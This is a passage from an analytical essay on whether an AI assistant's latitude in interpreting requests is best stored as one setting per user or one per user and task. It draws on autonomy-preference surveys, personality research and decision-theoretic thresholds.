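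Even the 5% attributed to tasks may partly reflect who rated them. Only editors rated editing tasks, and only credit analysts rated credit analysis. If editors are warier of AI than credit analysts about everything, that difference between people will appear in the model as a difference between tasks. To separate the two, researchers would need both groups to rate some of the same tasks, such as answering email.

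Shao and colleagues also repeated the analysis on 238 tasks with a stronger "signal", meaning that workers disagreed less than usual about them and their average lay unusually far from the overall mean. The task share rose to 40.5%. This selection raises the share almost automatically, because it removes variation within tasks and keeps variation between them, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary tasks. The result does show that workers broadly agree about some tasks, and a single default would work best for those.

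Task averages can look more informative than they are when few people rate each task. The survey had 7,016 ratings before filtering, so its 844 tasks averaged at most about eight each. With eight ratings, the leftover variance adds 1.254/8, or about 0.16, to the variance of a task's average, more than twice the 0.066 that comes from real differences between tasks. A ranking of tasks by average rating therefore depends heavily on which workers happened to answer.

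Averaging also conceals how people disagreed. In the earlier survey reported in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), people rated 100 tasks from 1 for "human only" to 4 for "AI only". When the five responses for each task were averaged, no task showed an overall preference for full automation. But a task averages 2.4 whether five people answer 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 or 1, 1, 2, 4 and 4. A moderate default would suit everyone in the first group but almost no one in the second.

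### Why clear differences between tasks can explain so little

People treat some tasks differently from others. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none of it) to 4 (all of it). Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario in each of nine areas of life, for 2,601 ratings in total.

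| Area | Average automation wanted (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

The 0.89-point gap between travel and mental health is far too large to be sampling error, but the area of life accounts for only about 4% of the variation in answers. The variance between the averages for the nine areas is about 0.066, while the published distribution of answers implies a total variance of about 1.67.

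This is possible because people disagree so much within each area. About 10% of respondents wanted AI to do none of a travel task, and about 10% wanted it to do all of a mental health task. With 289 ratings per area, these differences mostly cancel out, so Wheeler and colleagues can estimate each average precisely. But they don't cancel out when an assistant has to guess what one person wants. If it always guesses the overall average, its typical error (root mean squared error) is about 1.29 points, and using the average for each area reduces that only to 1.27.

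Squaring also reduces the contribution of moderate differences. Travel is 0.34 points above the overall average, which becomes 0.12 when squared. Mental health is the only area more than 0.35 points from the average, and it accounts for half of the variance between areas.

The 4% is for broad areas and could be higher for specific tasks. The workplace area, for example, includes both organising receipts and screening job applicants. When respondents described how they wanted AI to help, 76.8% of those given the appointment scheduling scenario asked it to carry out the task, while 91.9% of those given the emotional distress scenario asked for help or guidance. The 45 scenarios averaged fewer than 60 ratings each, which Wheeler and colleagues considered too few to compare individual tasks.

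The share of variation attributed to tasks also depends on which tasks the researchers choose. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks. The agent found a tuition deadline in a folder, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and checked an assignment before submission. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

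The email task averaged 4.65, and the other four averaged between 2.40 and 2.85. The published averages and standard deviations imply that tasks account for about 30% of the variance in the 20 students' ratings, but only about 1.5% if the email task is excluded. How much tasks appear to matter therefore depends heavily on whether the researchers included that one task.

The students' answers about email concern permission more than latitude. One student said they had told the agent to send the email, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text instead of following the instruction literally.

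The scheduling task is more relevant to latitude. The agent saved a schedule as a file, and eight of the 20 students wrote that this surprised them. But they rated their wish for approval on that task at only 2.55 on average, so a researcher looking at the approval ratings alone would have missed the problem.

### Signs of an interaction

The students only partly agreed on how to order the tasks. If they had differed only in how much autonomy they wanted in general, they would all have put the tasks in the same order. Pochampally and colleagues report *Kendall's W*, which measures how far people agree when they rank the same items, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement. With 20 people, chance alone would give about 0.05. W was 0.44 for approval and 0.20 for trust in the agent.

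Ranking each student's five ratings removes differences in their general level, because everyone's ranks have the same average. W is the share of the variation in ranks that follows a common order of tasks. The rest, 56% for approval and 80% for trust, comes from students ordering the tasks differently. Some of this may be the lasting user-by-task interaction, but much of it could be noise, since each student rated each task once. Apart from email, the tasks had similar averages, so a small error in a rating could easily change their order.

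Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) offer a more specific hint in *Preserving Sense of Agency*. They asked 21 people to rank four kinds of household robot for different tasks: one that was fully autonomous, one that learned from the user's demonstrations, one controlled remotely by someone outside the home, and one controlled by the user. For watering plants and fetching mail, most people preferred one of the first two, which act by themselves. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, they overwhelmingly preferred to control the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last.

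Participants agreed less about feeding a dog or playing board games with a sick parent. Controlling the robot was again the most common first choice, but 43% preferred the robot they had taught to the one with an outside operator, and the rest preferred the reverse. About a fifth of participants mentioned distrusting outside operators, and all of them preferred the robot they had taught. If this distrust affects people's choices much more for caring for relatives than for watering plants, it produces an interaction between person and task. Yang and colleagues did not estimate this interaction. Their statistical model covers how much control people felt they would have over each robot and doesn't compare tasks.

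Choudhuri and colleagues measured one possible cause of an interaction between user and task. Developers rated how strongly they identified with each task, and those who identified with it more accepted less autonomy. When this rating was one standard deviation higher, the odds of letting AI decide without approval were 22% lower. One developer didn't want AI to write all the code from a design because they enjoyed coding. If a colleague is just as attached to testing but indifferent to coding, the two will want different things from an assistant on each task, and a fixed offset for each user can't capture that.

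The association in the developers' ratings could come from general differences between developers, because some people may identify strongly with all of their work. Chiatti and colleagues ruled out this kind of explanation in their analysis of trust by subtracting each participant's average trust from their rating on each trial. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a higher level of delegation were about 15 times as high. But all the trials were video questions, so the result shows that people vary from one request to the next within one kind of task. An assistant could easily mistake that variation for a difference between kinds of task.

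In Wheeler and colleagues' model, each extra point of trust in an AI agent for a given scenario went with 0.47 points more automation, while a person's general attitude to AI had almost no separate effect. This may not show that preferences are tied to the task, because people who like AI in general probably also trust it more in each scenario, so the trust rating may already include much of the effect of general attitude. Wheeler and colleagues didn't test whether any predictor worked differently in different areas, and they leave that to follow-up studies.

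### A survey that could isolate the interaction

None of these studies isolates the user-by-task interaction, and no other published survey of AI autonomy appears to do so. The designs mix the interaction with different sources of variation. In this table, the shares for Shao and Chiatti exclude the variance that measured predictors explain, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Share between people | Share between tasks | Where the interaction ends up |
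|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhuri and colleagues | 42% | Under 7% | Mostly with error |
| Shao and colleagues | Not estimated | 5% | With person differences and error |
| Wheeler and colleagues | Not reported | About 4% | With person differences and error |
| Pochampally and colleagues, wish for approval | Not reported | About 30% | With person differences and error |
| Chiatti and colleagues | About 85% | None, with one kind of task | In the person share |

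Attempts to predict individual users' permission decisions, covered in a later section, are also relevant, though they don't measure how much of the variance comes from people and how much from tasks. A survey could measure this directly if the same people rated the same kinds of task more than once.

Suppose researchers recruit 300 people who all write code, send email and brainstorm with an assistant. They choose eight kinds of task and write two different requests for each, such as a fix to a payment function and a fix to a login page. Every participant sees one request of each kind on the first day and the other a month later. Half see the payment fix first and half see the login fix first, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the request from the effect of the day. They also randomize the order of tasks within each day, because Chiatti and colleagues' participants became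 more willing to delegate as the session went on, with the odds rising by 22% per trial.

To measure latitude rather than autonomy, the researchers would have participants choose among finished responses that range from strictly literal to very free. The assistant would have the same permissions in every case. Otherwise, participants who worry about an email going out too soon would appear to want literal execution.

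Each participant gives only 16 ratings, but these are enough to separate the interaction. The researchers compare pairs of ratings and calculate their *covariance*, which measures how much two ratings tend to deviate from the overall mean in the same direction. Two ratings have a positive covariance only to the extent that they share a source of variation.

| Pair of ratings | What the two ratings share |
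|---|---|
| Different users, same kind of task, different requests | Task effect |
| Same user, different kinds of task, different days | Person effect |
| Same user, same kind of task, different requests and days | Person effect, task effect and interaction |

Subtracting the first two covariances from the last gives the variance of the interaction. If they are 0.4, 0.6 and 1.3, the interaction has a variance of 0.3. Task defaults with a user offset could then capture 1.0 of the 1.3 points of stable variance, or 77%. If the last covariance is 1.0 instead, there is no interaction, and storing separate values for each user-task pair would bring no benefit. An unusual mood or a badly worded request doesn't affect the result on average, because the two ratings in a pair come from different days and different requests.

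If a smaller group rated some of the same requests on both days, the researchers could tell how much of the remaining variation comes from differences between requests of the same kind and how much from day-to-day changes in what a person wants.

Wheeler and colleagues' survey already has most of what such a study needs. It has five scenarios in each of nine areas, and every respondent rated one scenario per area. If the researchers invited the same people back to rate a different scenario in each area, they could estimate the interaction for automation preferences without writing new material.

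## The argument for one setting per user

The simplest way to personalise latitude is to store one value for each user. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. People have stable general dispositions toward control and delegation.
2. Differences between tasks are largely shared, so common defaults can carry them.
3. What remains is too small or too unstable to store.
4. One setting is easy to understand, predict and correct.

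The second premise supports a user offset over an absolute level, because an absolute level doesn't use task defaults. Anyone defending an absolute level has to claim instead that tasks barely differ.

### Stable averages and changeable behaviour

Psychologists argued for decades over a general version of the first premise. Many assumed that a conscientious or sociable person would rank above others on that trait in most situations. In 1929, Theodore Newcomb tested this using daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, such as how much of the time each boy talked at the table. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, where 1 would mean that the boys ranked in the same order in every situation and 0 would mean that a boy's rank in one situation did not help predict his rank in another. The result shocked Newcomb, according to *Toward an Integrative Science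 of the Person* (Mischel, 2004).

Walter Mischel's 1968 book, *Personality and Assessment*, turned such findings into a crisis for the field. Fleeson (2004) recounts in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* that correlations between behaviour in different situations were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4 in the studies Mischel reviewed. Mischel concluded that global traits were "excessively crude, gross units" to capture the distinctions people make between situations, and he still held this view in 2004.

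If latitude followed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, a user's general disposition would account for about 30% of the differences between users on any one task. Even a perfectly measured offset would leave the other 70% unexplained.

Defenders of traits replied that researchers should average a person's behaviour over many situations instead of testing traits in single ones. Fleeson's 2001 research shows the benefit of averaging. In studies of this kind, people carry a small device for a few weeks and use it several times a day to rate how extraverted or conscientious they are being at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 7. Fleeson found that a typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than people's averages varied from each other. Yet people's averages in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages in another.

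The two findings are compatible because passing influences cancel out in an average. If single occasions correlate at 0.3, averages of 20 occasions correlate at (20 × 0.3)/(1 + 19 × 0.3), or 0.90. Fleeson concluded that both sides of the debate were right, because traits predict how people act over weeks but not how they act at a given moment. An assistant can therefore learn the average latitude a user prefers and expect it to hold next month, but that average is a much weaker guide to any single request, which is where the assistant has to apply it.

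Newer studies give somewhat more support to the first premise. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, differences between people accounted for 48% to 58% of the variance in momentary personality ratings. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports 31% to 55% for older adults' daily behaviour. Some of this between-person variance may come from people's steady habits in using the rating scale.

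People also differ reliably in how much they vary. In the study of older adults, the variability of a person's extraverted experiences in one week correlated at 0.82 with their variability in the next. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) describes a trait as a distribution of momentary states, together with the mechanisms that produce them. A stored setting could likewise record both the centre and the spread of a user's preferred latitude. For a user with a wide spread, the assistant would rely less on the stored centre and more on the request.

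### What an average leaves out

Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare averaging to describing a climate. San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, but a forecaster who knew only that could not predict the weather on a particular day. Mischel and Shoda argue that some of the variation that averaging removes is as lasting as the average.

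Their evidence came from another summer camp, where observers watched children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each over six weeks. They recorded each child's behaviour, such as verbal aggression, in five situations: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child made a friendly approach, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. The researchers compared each child with the others in the same situation. This removes the behaviour that is normal for the situation, much as subtracting a task's default removes what most users want for that task.

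The researchers compared two separate sets of observations of each child and found that the ups and downs left in each child's profile recurred. If children differed only in how aggressive they were in general, these ups and downs would be noise and would not recur. The average correlation between the two sets was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk. One child was far more aggressive than the others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when a peer was friendly. A second child was at their most aggressive when a peer was friendly.

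Mischel and Shoda call these *if-then* patterns, such as "if an adult warns the child, then the child lashes out." Mischel later distinguished a profile's *elevation*, which is its average level, from its *shape*. A user offset records the elevation. The shape is the user-by-task interaction, so an assistant can keep it only by storing information about particular tasks.

The camp was a treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, and the observers recorded what children did rather than what they wanted, so its correlations don't estimate how stable preferences for latitude are. They do undermine the assumption that when a person's average is steady, the variation around it is noise. Mischel also argues that telling situations apart is a skill, and that people cope worse when they respond the same way everywhere. By that standard, a developer who wants literal execution in payment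 code and free interpretation for product names has a consistent preference that depends on the task.

### Trust that people bring with them

Research on automation offers more direct support for a general disposition. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes Hoff and Bashir's model, which has three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. It exists before they use a particular system and varies with age, gender, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances at the time, which for a driver include the weather, their self-confidence and whether the car is overtaking. Learned trust is a person's evaluation of one system over time. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* attributes it to both past experience and the current interaction.

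Only dispositional trust gives a reason for one setting per user. Situational trust depends on both the task and the moment. Learned trust is specific to a user and a particular assistant, which complicates any stored preference. If Ben lowers his setting because the assistant has broken his build twice, the setting will still reflect his judgment of that assistant after a better model replaces it.

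The model is more useful as a vocabulary than as evidence. Karg, Jäger and Asprion note in *Trust in AI Revisited* (2026) that frameworks borrowed from trust in automation remain "largely theoretical and insufficiently validated" for AI. A user can also trust an assistant and still want to give it little latitude. The developer in the first example may trust the assistant to write excellent error handling but want only one number changed, because she has to review every line.

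### Whose task defaults?

Common defaults can account for the differences between tasks only if users agree on how tasks compare. The measure of this agreement is the task variance divided by the sum of the task variance and the interaction variance. This is the share of the lasting differences between tasks, as individual users experience them, that all users have in common. It is 100% in the parallel case and 50% in the crossed case.

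*Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation* (Lakey, 2016) reviews figures from other areas of psychology that allow the same calculation. In 22 samples, people rated how anxious they would feel in situations such as setting off on a long drive, giving a speech to a large group or receiving a summons from the police. The situation accounted for 7% of the variance, the person for 8% and the interaction between them for 17%. So only 7/24, or about 29%, of the differences between situations were common to everyone. In one study of five broad personality traits, the person, the situation and the interaction each accounted for about 12% of the variance, so about half of the differences between situations were common to everyone.

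On average, people showed some agreement that a police summons is more alarming than a car journey, though most of us would expect broad agreement. That agreement left most of each person's pattern unexplained. Nobody has published this ratio for latitude, so "largely shared" is a guess about users that could be badly wrong.

If a company based its defaults on the averages from Wheeler and colleagues' survey, they would reflect people who had all used AI before. About 62% of them had a positive or very positive attitude to AI, and 54% used language models at least daily. A negative offset would correct the defaults for newcomers if they are warier by the same amount on every task, but not if they are warier about money and health but not about travel.

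In practice, a product's developer often chooses the default, which may suit neither the average user nor the current one. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who had never used AI agents try two commercial ones, Operator and Manus. When making slides, some participants wanted to be closely involved in designing each one, while others were content for the agent to propose an outline and build the whole deck. The agents tended to work as if everyone wanted minimal involvement. One participant who asked for slides about bats got many pictures and little text, and felt that the agent had treated them as an expert who could talk over the images.

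A default in the middle isn't a safe compromise either. For personal finance tasks, 18.7% of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted AI to do none of the task and 17.0% wanted it to do everything. Offsets can serve both groups if each group feels the same way about other tasks as it does about finance. Otherwise, the company could keep separate defaults for recognisable groups, such as professional developers and hobbyists. This requires just one label per user, but it helps only if the label predicts how a user's preferences differ between tasks.

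### Small on average, large for some

Both parts of the third premise describe averages. Even if the interaction is small on average, it can be very large for a few users.

In a hypothetical group of 100 users, 98 want the assistant to take little latitude with production fixes and a lot with brainstorming. The other two are novelists who run small apps. They can't read code, so they want the assistant to do whatever keeps the app working. They want to come up with their own ideas, so when they brainstorm, they want it only to list variations they have specified.

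| | Production fix | Brainstorm | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 users want | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 users want | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Task default (average) | 3.12 | 8.88 | 6 |

The interaction accounts for 0.47 of the table's total variance of 6, or about 8%, which a researcher could reasonably call small. The other 98 users are never more than 0.12 points from what they want, but the two novelists are 5.88 points away on both production fixes and brainstorming. An offset can't help the novelists because their average is 6, the same as everyone else's. An absolute level of 6 would suit them better, since it would miss by only three points on those tasks.

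An average can also hide differences in stability. At Mischel and Shoda's camp, the profile of the child who lashed out after warnings recurred with a correlation of 0.89, against 0.49 for the child who lashed out at friendly approaches. The average across all the children was 0.47. If an assistant stores no task-specific patterns because the average one is too unstable, it loses those of the most predictable users.

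The apparent size of the interaction also depends on how researchers measure it. Lakey describes a study in which strangers played a warfare video game in pairs, changing partners. The particular pairing accounted for 74% of the variance in players' ratings of their own performance, but 35% of the variance in objective scores. The share explained by the player's general skill rose from 23% for the ratings to 63% for the scores. Surveys that ask people how much latitude they want might similarly exaggerate how much their preferences depend on the task. The third premise could therefore be true of most users even if a survey seemed to contradict it.

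### One setting, many behaviours

One control is easier to find and remember than twenty, but users can predict its effect only if they know what its values mean in each task. Turning up a control labelled "proactive" might lead the assistant to rewrite the code around a production fix, suggest names that break the one-word rule in a brainstorm, or send an email draft before the user has read it. A user who turned it up to get better names could not foresee the sent email, since sending is a matter of permission rather than latitude.

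Even researchers use the word "proactive" differently. Shome and colleagues discuss "proactivity" in terms of how involved users want to be in shaping the result. Wheeler and colleagues use "proactive" for requests that an assistant monitor something, send reminders or help on an ongoing basis. Such requests appeared in 13.4% of their respondents' descriptions of the help they wanted.

A plainer label would not entirely solve this, because people separate things that a single scale combines. In Wheeler and colleagues' model, people who wanted AI to take the lead also wanted it to do more of the task, but how much collaboration they thought the task needed did not affect how much they wanted it to do. In about a quarter of the descriptions, respondents asked the AI both to assist and to carry out work itself. Neither "high" nor "low" describes the request of one respondent, who wanted the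 AI to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

People who call themselves consistent may also mean that their behaviour varies with the situation in a stable way. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students whose conscientiousness Mischel and another colleague had tracked in classrooms, dormitories and libraries. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent from one situation to another than the rest. But their if-then patterns were stable, with an average correlation near 0.5, while those of the other students were barely stable. A user who tells an assistant "I'm always hands-off" during set-up may likewise mean that they always treat coding one way and email another. If so, storing the answer as a single high value would misrepresent what they meant.

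A single setting is easy to correct only when users agree on how much more latitude some tasks should get than others. In the crossed case, Ben wants 6 for production fixes, 6 for brainstorming and 9 for email, but the defaults plus an offset of +1 give him 5, 8 and 8. After a production fix that is too literal, he raises his offset to +2. Production fixes and email are now right, but brainstorming is three points too free instead of two, and his total squared error rises from 6 to 9. The next time he brainstorms, he will probably turn the setting back down. An assistant could take these reversals as a sign that he needs more than one value.

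In the parallel case, the same kind of correction works well. If Ben starts with no offset, production fixes are one point too literal for him. Raising his offset to +1 corrects production fixes, brainstorming and email together. The assistant can't tell from a single complaint which case applies, so it should treat the complaint as evidence about one task until complaints about other tasks confirm that the same correction applies to them.

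### Why an offset is easier to defend than an absolute level

Giving a user one absolute level is equivalent to giving them an offset from task defaults that are all equal. Letting the defaults differ by task therefore can't increase the average error across users, as long as the assistant estimates the defaults well and can tell which task it is doing.

The gain may be slight, since most surveys of autonomy found only small differences between broad kinds of task. The case for the offset is much stronger, mainly because it works even if tasks differ a lot, while an absolute level works only if they differ a little.

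An offset depends on the assistant recognising the task. In the parallel case, Ben wants 4 for production fixes and 10 for brainstorming. An assistant that mistakes a production fix for a brainstorm will use 10, for a squared error of 36, while an absolute level of 7 would give an error of 9 on either task. With only these two tasks, the offset is still better on average if the assistant confuses them less than a quarter of the time. But the two mistakes are not equally serious, since an overly literal brainstorm wastes a minute and a freely rewritten payment function can charge customers twice. When the assistant can't tell which task it is doing, it should use the more literal default or ask.

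## The argument for a setting per user and task

The developer at the online shop wants the assistant to have little latitude with payment code and a lot with product names. She decides both by comparing what she gains when it guesses right with what she loses when it guesses wrong, and she loses far more from a wrong guess in payment code. These gains and losses depend on both the user and the task, which is the main argument for storing a separate setting for each user-task pair.

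### When a guess is worth acting on

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) worked out this trade-off for LookOut, a Microsoft program. LookOut read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The program should act when acting has a higher expected utility than waiting.

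To apply this to latitude, let *p* be the probability that the user wants a change they didn't ask for. *B* is what they gain if they want the change and get it, and *C* is what they lose if they get it and don't want it. Making the change is worthwhile on average if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

*p > C/(B + C)*

Suppose that in payment code, a welcome extra change is worth 1 to the developer and an unwelcome one is worth −19, because she has to review it and it might charge customers twice. The assistant should make the change only if it is more than 19/20, or 95%, sure that she wants it. In a brainstorm, a good name she didn't ask for is also worth 1, but a bad one is worth only −0.25 because she can skip it. The threshold there is 0.25/1.25, or 20%. An assistant that is 60% sure of its guess should act on it in the brainstorm but not in the payment code.

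Asking adds two more thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking and another between asking and acting. Suppose the interruption from a question is a loss of 0.2 to the developer, whatever she answers. For payment code, asking is then best when the probability is between 0.2 and about 0.99. In the brainstorm, asking is never best, because a bad name is hardly worse for her than a question. A user who expects constant questions about one task and none about another may be applying the same values to both.

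### How steady values produce an interaction

A lower threshold means more latitude. For illustration, we can convert each threshold to the earlier scale by subtracting it from 1 and multiplying the result by 10, which gives the developer a latitude of 0.5 for payment code and 8 for brainstorming.

A colleague of hers has the same tastes but works on a service with thorough automated tests, where anyone can undo a release in seconds. The harm from an unwelcome change is 1 for this colleague, so the threshold for production fixes is 0.5 and the latitude is 5. The two differ by 4.5 points on production fixes, but both want 8 for brainstorming. The best combination of task defaults and user offsets would miss each of the four levels by about 1.1 points. Each person's values are consistent, but the latitude that follows from them belongs to the person and the task together.

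It doesn't follow that the assistant has to store a level for every pair. Suppose another user minds every unwelcome change exactly twice as much as the developer does:

| | Payment fix | Email | Brainstorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's loss from an unwelcome change | 19 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Developer's latitude | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| Cautious user's loss | 38 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Cautious user's latitude | 0.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

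The gap between them is 0.2 points for payment fixes, 1.7 for email and 1.3 for brainstorming. As with Cara's multiplier, a single factor, here two, accounts for the whole interaction. An assistant that knew this factor and how much harm a mistake usually does in each task could calculate all three levels. It would need separate values only if the factor changed between tasks, for example if the user were twice as cautious as the developer about code but half as cautious about email.

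The colleague's case is different because it depends on a fact about the project. If the assistant records "likes initiative in production fixes", the record will be wrong as soon as the colleague moves to a service without tests. If it instead records why the colleague was relaxed, it can tell when that reason no longer applies. LookOut's users could enter either utilities or thresholds. Utilities are closer to the reasons, and a program can use them to recalculate the thresholds when circumstances change.

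The same model also allows for differences between occasions of the same task. In Horvitz's examples, an unwanted calendar window bothers a user more when they are concentrating on something else and less when they have a large screen.

### Programmers who switch modes

Surveys of autonomy find average differences between tasks, but observational studies show that the same person's preferences change. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 programmers using an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed. They identified two modes. In *acceleration*, the programmer knows what to write next and uses Copilot to write it faster. In *exploration*, the programmer is unsure how to proceed and uses it to look at the options.

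Programmers wanted very different amounts of help in the two modes. When accelerating, they wanted Copilot to finish the line or block they were writing and then stop. One looked at a 16-line suggestion for four seconds and said, "Oh God, no." When exploring, many compared several suggestions, and one accepted a 40-line block because it was close enough to edit.

The same programmer could react in both ways within one task. While checking whether a chat message began with a slash, one participant got a long suggestion, said it was far more than they needed, and deleted all but the first line. While writing a function to handle messages, the same participant accepted a 15-line suggestion, kept its structure, and deleted the details.

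The mode depended mainly on whether the programmer could break the task into steps they understood. Barke and colleagues designed one task, in two halves, to test this. All four participants who did it knew how to generate Fibonacci numbers and accelerated through that half. The other half involved a plotting library they didn't know well, which led them to explore. On a string puzzle that encouraged exploring, one participant worked out the method early and spent 15.8 minutes accelerating and 3.4 minutes exploring.

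Knowing how to break down a task is specific to a person and a task, so it could produce an interaction. But the study also found signs that the user and the task each have a separate effect. Programmers who used the language professionally spent more time accelerating, and everyone who worked on the chat client, which involved unfamiliar networking code, spent more time exploring. Each participant did only one of the four tasks, so the study can't show how much each effect contributes. Knowledge also grows with practice. A programmer who explores while making their first chart may accelerate through the tenth, and a level stored after the first would then be too high.

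Assistants have changed a lot since 2022. The review *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) distinguishes code completion from dialogue and from agents that work independently. *Code with Me or for Me* (2025) found that agents seemed particularly good for exploration but less clearly useful for acceleration. Participants could often complete unfamiliar tasks, and with less effort, but not necessarily in less time.

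Developers can now also tell the assistant which mode they want. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to the coding assistants Cursor and Copilot. In about 6% of messages, developers negotiated how the AI should behave, with instructions ranging from "only analyze; do not modify the code" to "you decide". The study counts messages rather than people, so it doesn't show how many developers gave both kinds of instruction.

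### Brainstorming and execution

*Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change outside programming. Six people designed hardware products, such as a device for keeping track of everyday objects, with ChatGPT and with an experimental system that suggested when to split a conversation into branches. In interviews afterwards, one participant said they welcomed suggestions while brainstorming but didn't want "new branches interrupting the execution workflow" once they had chosen a direction. Another, much like Copilot's users, ignored suggestions when confident and welcomed them when they had no idea how to approach a problem.

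Participants also differed in how much initiative they wanted from the AI overall. One preferred to control the workflow and worried that a proactive AI might influence their judgment, while another believed that AI could handle everything. Li and colleagues conclude that no single strategy for AI initiative can suit all users in all phases. A default for each task, adjusted by a fixed amount for each user, would also fit that conclusion, since everyone might want fewer suggestions during execution. The AI's suggestions were about how to organise the conversation, so the study is only indirect evidence about how freely an assistant should interpret a request.

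*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper from June 2026, argues more broadly that even one user's preferences vary with expertise, urgency, stress and stakes. One of its examples compares an engineer debugging production code with a student learning to program, but both the person and the task differ, so it can't show which one matters. A better example is the same user wanting one kind of response when casually exploring a topic and another when making a critical decision.

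The paper concludes that no static model of preferences can capture such changes. If so, that also counts against a fixed table of user-task pairs. The paper proposes adapting over three timescales: the immediate context guides each response, the session reveals temporary goals, and long-term learning captures stable characteristics. User-task pairs don't fit neatly into any of these, because a preference about payment code can last for years and still apply to only a few requests a month.

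### What research on risk-taking suggests

A user who lets an assistant depart from the wording of a request risks a wrong guess, and psychologists have long debated whether willingness to take risks is one trait or several. Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, asked US students how likely they were to do risky things in five areas: money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. The items included betting a day's income on horses, trying bungee jumping and asking the boss for a raise.

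In one of their studies, Weber and colleagues counted a student as risk-seeking or risk-averse in an area if the student's score was more than one standard deviation above or below that area's average. Of 116 students, none were risk-averse in all five areas and only four were risk-seeking in all five. They concluded that risk-taking is specific to each area.

But the same table shows that only two students were risk-seeking in one area and risk-averse in another, when about 33 would have been if the areas were unrelated. The scores are relative to each area's average, so they are comparable to preferences for latitude after subtracting the task defaults. This pattern suggests that a user offset would often at least adjust the setting in the right direction. The researchers had chosen students to cover the full range of risk attitudes, which probably makes people look more consistent than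 an ordinary sample would.

Variation within one person is also easy to overinterpret. Blais and Weber (2006), in *A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations*, found about seven times as much variation within participants as between them, but some of that is common to everyone. In the 2002 research, students' average willingness on a five-point scale was 3.63 for social risks and 1.65 for gambling. A default for each area would capture that difference.

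Weber and colleagues also tested whether people's values were more stable than their behaviour. They modelled each person's willingness to take a risk as a weighted sum of the benefit they expected and the danger they perceived. Perceived danger made 107 of the 116 students less willing to take a risk. Much of the difference between areas came from how dangerous or rewarding people thought the activities were. Similarly, the developer and her colleague want different latitude because mistakes are more serious for one of them than for the other.

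The size of this aversion was less consistent than its direction. Students who were more put off by danger than their peers in one area were not reliably more put off in another. If caution about an assistant's mistakes works the same way, a single factor for each user, like the factor of two above, won't predict their level for a new task. However, each estimate rested on only ten answers, so a weak relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. It is also uncertain which is cause and which is effect, since people may decide an activity is safe because they like it.

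Later research supports both a general trait and specific ones. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking, including questionnaires, gambling tasks and reports of habits such as smoking. In *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, Frey, Duncan and Weber (2020) gave 3,123 US adults a later version of Weber's questionnaire. Both teams estimated how much of the variation came from one general factor and how much from specific factors, such as recreation or investment. A model with only a general factor fitted the 2020 questionnaire answers badly.

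| Share of total variance | 39 varied measures (2017) | One questionnaire (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | 19% | 17% |
| Specific factors | 12% | 27% |
| Unexplained | 69% | 56% |

The general factor explains slightly under a fifth of the total in both cases, but the specific share more than doubles when all the questions come from a scale designed to separate areas of life. A survey of latitude could similarly find a larger interaction only because it asked several similar questions about each task.

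The general factor was also substantially more stable than the specific factors: when 109 participants repeated the 2017 tests six months later, their two sets of general-factor scores correlated at 0.85. This supports the claim that what remains after a user offset may be too unstable to store, although the specific factors were based on fewer measures, which tends to make scores less reliable.

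Frey, Duncan and Weber found that four profiles, each a typical combination of general and specific attitudes, described 66% of their participants. If preferences for latitude cluster in the same way, an assistant could compromise by storing one profile per user, which would give some of the benefit of separate values for each task. About a third of users would still need another approach.

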